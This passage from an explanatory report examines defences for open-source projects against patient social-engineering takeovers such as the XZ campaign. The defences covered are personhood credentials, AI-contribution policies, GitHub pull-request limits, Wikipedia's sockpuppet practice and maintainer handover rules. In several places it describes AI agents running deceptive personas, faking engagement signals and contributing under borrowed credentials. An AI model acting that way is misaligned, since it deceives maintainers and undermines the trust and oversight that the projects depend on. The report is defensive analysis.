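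Volunteer projects have more to lose from demanding identity documents. They would have to store copies of passports securely, and contributors who use a pseudonym because of their government, their employer or a stalker would probably leave. A project that can't check names can still improve the process that delivers its code. Participants in a government summit described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) said it was important to identify who develops the software they use, but noted that users of open-source software trust the code and the process that delivered it, whereas users of a commercial product have to trust the seller.

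### Proving that someone is a person

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a person without revealing which one. It works roughly like this:

1. An issuer confirms offline that somebody is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. A government could, for example, give one to each holder of a tax number.
2. The credential sits on the person's own device.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website learns that the credential is valid, but neither the website nor the issuer can trace it to the holder.
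4. The credential can also generate a separate pseudonym for each website, so that one person can't open many accounts on the same site.

*Personhood credentials* argues that such credentials would keep working as AI improves because they rely on two things AI can't do: pass as a person in the physical world and break advanced cryptography. The alternatives to these credentials all have gaps. Fees, for instance, burden poorer users most and don't stop attackers who expect a large profit.

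In the XZ campaign, a credential would have made the sockpuppets harder to run. Tan, Kumar, Ens and Jansen would each have needed one, as would the two accounts that backed Jansen at Debian. But a credential, like the certificates that Friedman and Resnick proposed, would do very little against a single patient persona such as Tan, who could have been a real person with a real credential.

People can also lend or sell their credentials. The North Korean worker scheme already pays people for the use of their identities and bank accounts. An agent that has someone's credential can do all the work under it, because the credential shows only that a person exists, not that this person wrote the patch.

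LF Decentralized Trust wants to combine these credentials with others that record who knows whom. The combined system would replace the kernel's signed keys while keeping the relationships private. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), presented to kernel developers in October 2026, described it as "ready to be adopted", but that is the view of the people building it. An earlier trial took place at a one-day event with 200 attendees, who had no reason to cheat.

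Only 39% of the 229 open-source developers surveyed by Afroz and colleagues said they were likely to adopt verified identity or endorsement by trusted members as a defence against bad AI contributions. The most popular of the 11 defences in the survey, at 73%, was stricter automatic testing, which takes little effort and doesn't require anybody to judge a stranger.

### Rules for AI contributions

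Many projects have started writing policies on how contributors may use AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) collects 281 such policies from popular projects. About 83% allow or encourage AI-assisted code, and 15% forbid it. Two-thirds call for a lot of human involvement, which usually means a person must review, understand or test the work. Nearly half require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

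An earlier and smaller study, Hora's *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), found much the same, with 74% of 118 policies requiring a human in the loop. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so the later study's lower figure doesn't show that projects are relaxing their requirements.

The policies also describe what happens to people who ignore them. Of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues counted, 91 close the pull request, often without comment, 39 ban the user, and 26 ban fully autonomous agents. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, directly instructs agents to remove the project from their list of targets.

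An honest agent might obey that, and an honest contributor will disclose, but somebody directing a slow campaign will do neither. As a filter, these rules mostly affect people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. They are more useful once a maintainer becomes suspicious. Proving that a contributor is preparing a betrayal is very hard, but a maintainer who can show that an account hid its use of AI has a clear reason to remove it. Scott Shambaugh, for example, could close MJ Rathbun's pull request at Matplotlib by pointing to a rule.

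Hora and colleagues describe policies but don't measure their effects. Most of the policies are too new to evaluate, since 84 of the 92 separate policy files they tracked date from 2026, and projects had already revised half of them.

Afroz and colleagues propose asking newcomers for "proof of engagement", such as explaining why a change is needed, which alternatives failed, and how they would respond to criticism. This would stop people who send the same kind of patch to a hundred projects. It would do little to stop an agent that has spent a year on one project, because the agent would know the answers. Afroz and colleagues see a related problem with software that tries to measure engagement automatically, because AI can fake the signals as easily as it can write the patches.

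### GitHub's new controls

GitHub, where most of this work takes place, added several controls in 2026. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that in February projects gained the option to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. In June, they gained the option to limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and later that month to stop outsiders from opening bug reports. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) reports that in August organisations gained the option to set pull request limits for all their projects together.

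GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests an AI agent opens count towards the user's limit, while drafts don't. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. The article quotes three satisfied maintainers, including Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, who says, "It's helped us want to review pull requests again." This matters because exhausted maintainers are easier targets for social engineering. But the article gives no figures on how much noise the limits removed.

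Limits on pull requests within a single project would not have affected the cases that most resemble a slow campaign. Kai Gritun made only about one pull request per project, so such a limit would never have applied. GitHub says it is exploring controls across projects. Tan could have waited for Collin to deal with each patch before sending the next.

GitHub also plans to exempt contributors automatically if their accounts are old enough, they belong to the project's organisation, or the project has already merged their work. This is reasonable for a limit on spam, because a spammer is unlikely to spend a year preparing an account. But it would be a mistake for maintainers to use the same signals to decide whom to promote, because a patient attacker will have at least an old account and merged work.

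Strict entry rules burden newcomers most. One commenter on the February change called it "anti-OSS" (open-source software) because it would keep new members out, though others replied that maintainers have always been free to refuse contributions. In 2025, maintainers were already merging fewer pull requests from one-time contributors than expected. Afroz and colleagues warn that a project that shuts out newcomers may look stable for years while it runs out of people who could become maintainers. If they are right, strict entry rules could eventually leave more projects with a single overworked maintainer.

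### What Wikipedia has learned

Wikipedia has dealt with false accounts since the early 2000s, and most of its editors are pseudonymous. On the English-language site, an editor who wants to become an administrator, with the power to block users and delete pages, usually faces a week of public questions. Other editors review years of the candidate's work and then vote. Only accounts with at least 500 edits may vote, a threshold that used to take the operator of a false account a fair amount of work to reach. Since 2024, the site has also held elections by secret ballot.

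Anyone can report suspected sockpuppets on a public Wikipedia page. A few trusted volunteers can look up the internet addresses and browser details behind accounts, but Wikipedia keeps that data for only about 90 days, and a careful attacker can use a separate connection for each account. Investigators therefore also compare accounts' writing habits, interests and active hours, all of which agents could vary.

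In October 2021, an account called Eostrix ran for administrator on Wikipedia and had overwhelming support. Before the vote ended, the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles the site's most serious disputes, blocked the account as a sockpuppet of a banned editor. Hundreds of experienced people can examine a long record and find nothing wrong, because the record may be good. The committee caught the account because it was a small group whose job was to investigate, and it could look at evidence the voters didn't have.

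Some deceptions on Wikipedia lasted much longer. An editor called Essjay claimed to be a tenured professor of religion, became an administrator and then joined the Arbitration Committee. In early 2007 it emerged that Essjay was Ryan Jordan, a 24-year-old without those qualifications. Jordan apparently wanted to contribute and be respected, and much of the work was useful. On Chinese Wikipedia, a user known as Zhemao spent about a decade writing more than 200 articles on invented episodes of Russian history, and used sockpuppet accounts to support the hoax. A novelist exposed it in 2022 after trying to check the sources.

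Both personas survived partly because people found them helpful and had no particular reason to check. After the Essjay affair, Wikipedia's editors discussed verifying claimed qualifications and decided against it. Instead, they rely on the fact that other people can check and undo almost everything an administrator does. Since late 2024, a group of 25 experienced editors has also been able to force an administrator to seek approval again. Software projects can copy the public questioning and the recall procedure, but they can't undo a release that has already run on somebody's computer.

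### The maintainer under pressure

Collin faced Kumar and Ens alone, unpaid and in poor health. Ginn and Arasaratnam wrote the 2024 alert for the OpenSSF and OpenJS foundations that is still the best-known guidance on such takeovers. They call well-supported maintainers "the primary deterrent" and say that their technical advice, such as strong authentication, "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack".

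*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), which records a discussion among companies, blames the XZ attack on the project's having only one main maintainer. Adding a second is the obvious remedy, but it is also what Kumar and Ens demanded and what Collin got. Sharing control is safer if the maintainer starts looking before a crisis and asks people they already know, or a foundation, instead of accepting the most eager volunteer. Willing people are scarce, though. Sharing the work of sorting contributions was the least popular of the 11 strategies in Afroz and colleagues' survey, at 34%.

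Paid time would help with this shortage, though its main benefit would be making it easier to turn down a stranger's free help. Ginn and Arasaratnam point to Alpha-Omega, a project funded by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and to Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which both pay for work on important open-source software. They say paying developers for security work has had a "proven impact" on Node.js and jQuery, but give no numbers. If each report of a security flaw takes two to eight hours, ten paid hours a week would cover only one to five reports. Paid staff can be deceived too, as the Binance engineer was in the fake job interview that led to the theft of October 2026.

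#### Handovers

Ginn and Arasaratnam write that projects don't give away a maintainer's powers as a "quick fix" to any problem. A project could make this a fixed rule by requiring any transfer of control to take, say, six months from a public announcement, regardless of complaints or emergencies. An existing maintainer or an outside volunteer can still fix an urgent problem without gaining permanent rights.

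The rule probably wouldn't have stopped Tan, since the first firm evidence of Tan's commit access came six months after Collin announced a coming change. But the complainants would have had nothing to gain, and Collin could have answered them by pointing to a date. The rule would also give other developers time to ask who the new person is.

A simpler solution for a package its owner no longer wants, such as event-stream, is for the owner to mark it as abandoned and let the volunteer publish a copy under a new name. Users then have to choose to switch, so an impostor can't inherit two million downloads a week just by emailing the owner. The drawback is that users who don't notice the change will stop getting security fixes.

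#### Someone to ask, and permission to ignore

The impostors who approached the OpenJS Foundation in 2024 wrote to a council rather than to one exhausted volunteer, so several people could compare the emails. The foundation's team also recognised the pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation, warned their leaders, and reported it to the US government's cybersecurity agency. A maintainer who receives only one of these emails may see nothing odd about it, so an outside body that collects reports from several projects can notice patterns that no single project could.

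This evidence is encouraging but weak, because these impostors were so impatient. The body also has to be easy to reach. In the July 2026 test, the outsider who helped was a student who happened to look at the pull request.

Ginn and Arasaratnam advise maintainers to notice how a conversation makes them feel, because messages that cause self-doubt or a sense of not doing enough may be part of an attack. Rude but genuine users may also send such messages, so it is better to treat the feeling as a reason to slow down and ask somebody else than as proof of an attack.

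Maintainers also need to know that they are allowed not to answer. Bachmeyer (2024), replying to the alert, suggests being suspicious of anyone who claims a project has security flaws but gives no details that would help fix them. A project could state publicly that it ignores such claims, along with complaints about speed and demands for new maintainers. It would still answer specific reports of flaws and fair questions, such as Dennis Ens's first question about the Java version.

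Nobody has published a controlled test of whether any of these protections makes a maintainer harder to manipulate. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have consenting maintainers look after an invented project for a few weeks, send them all the same complaints, and give only half of them a handover rule and someone to call.
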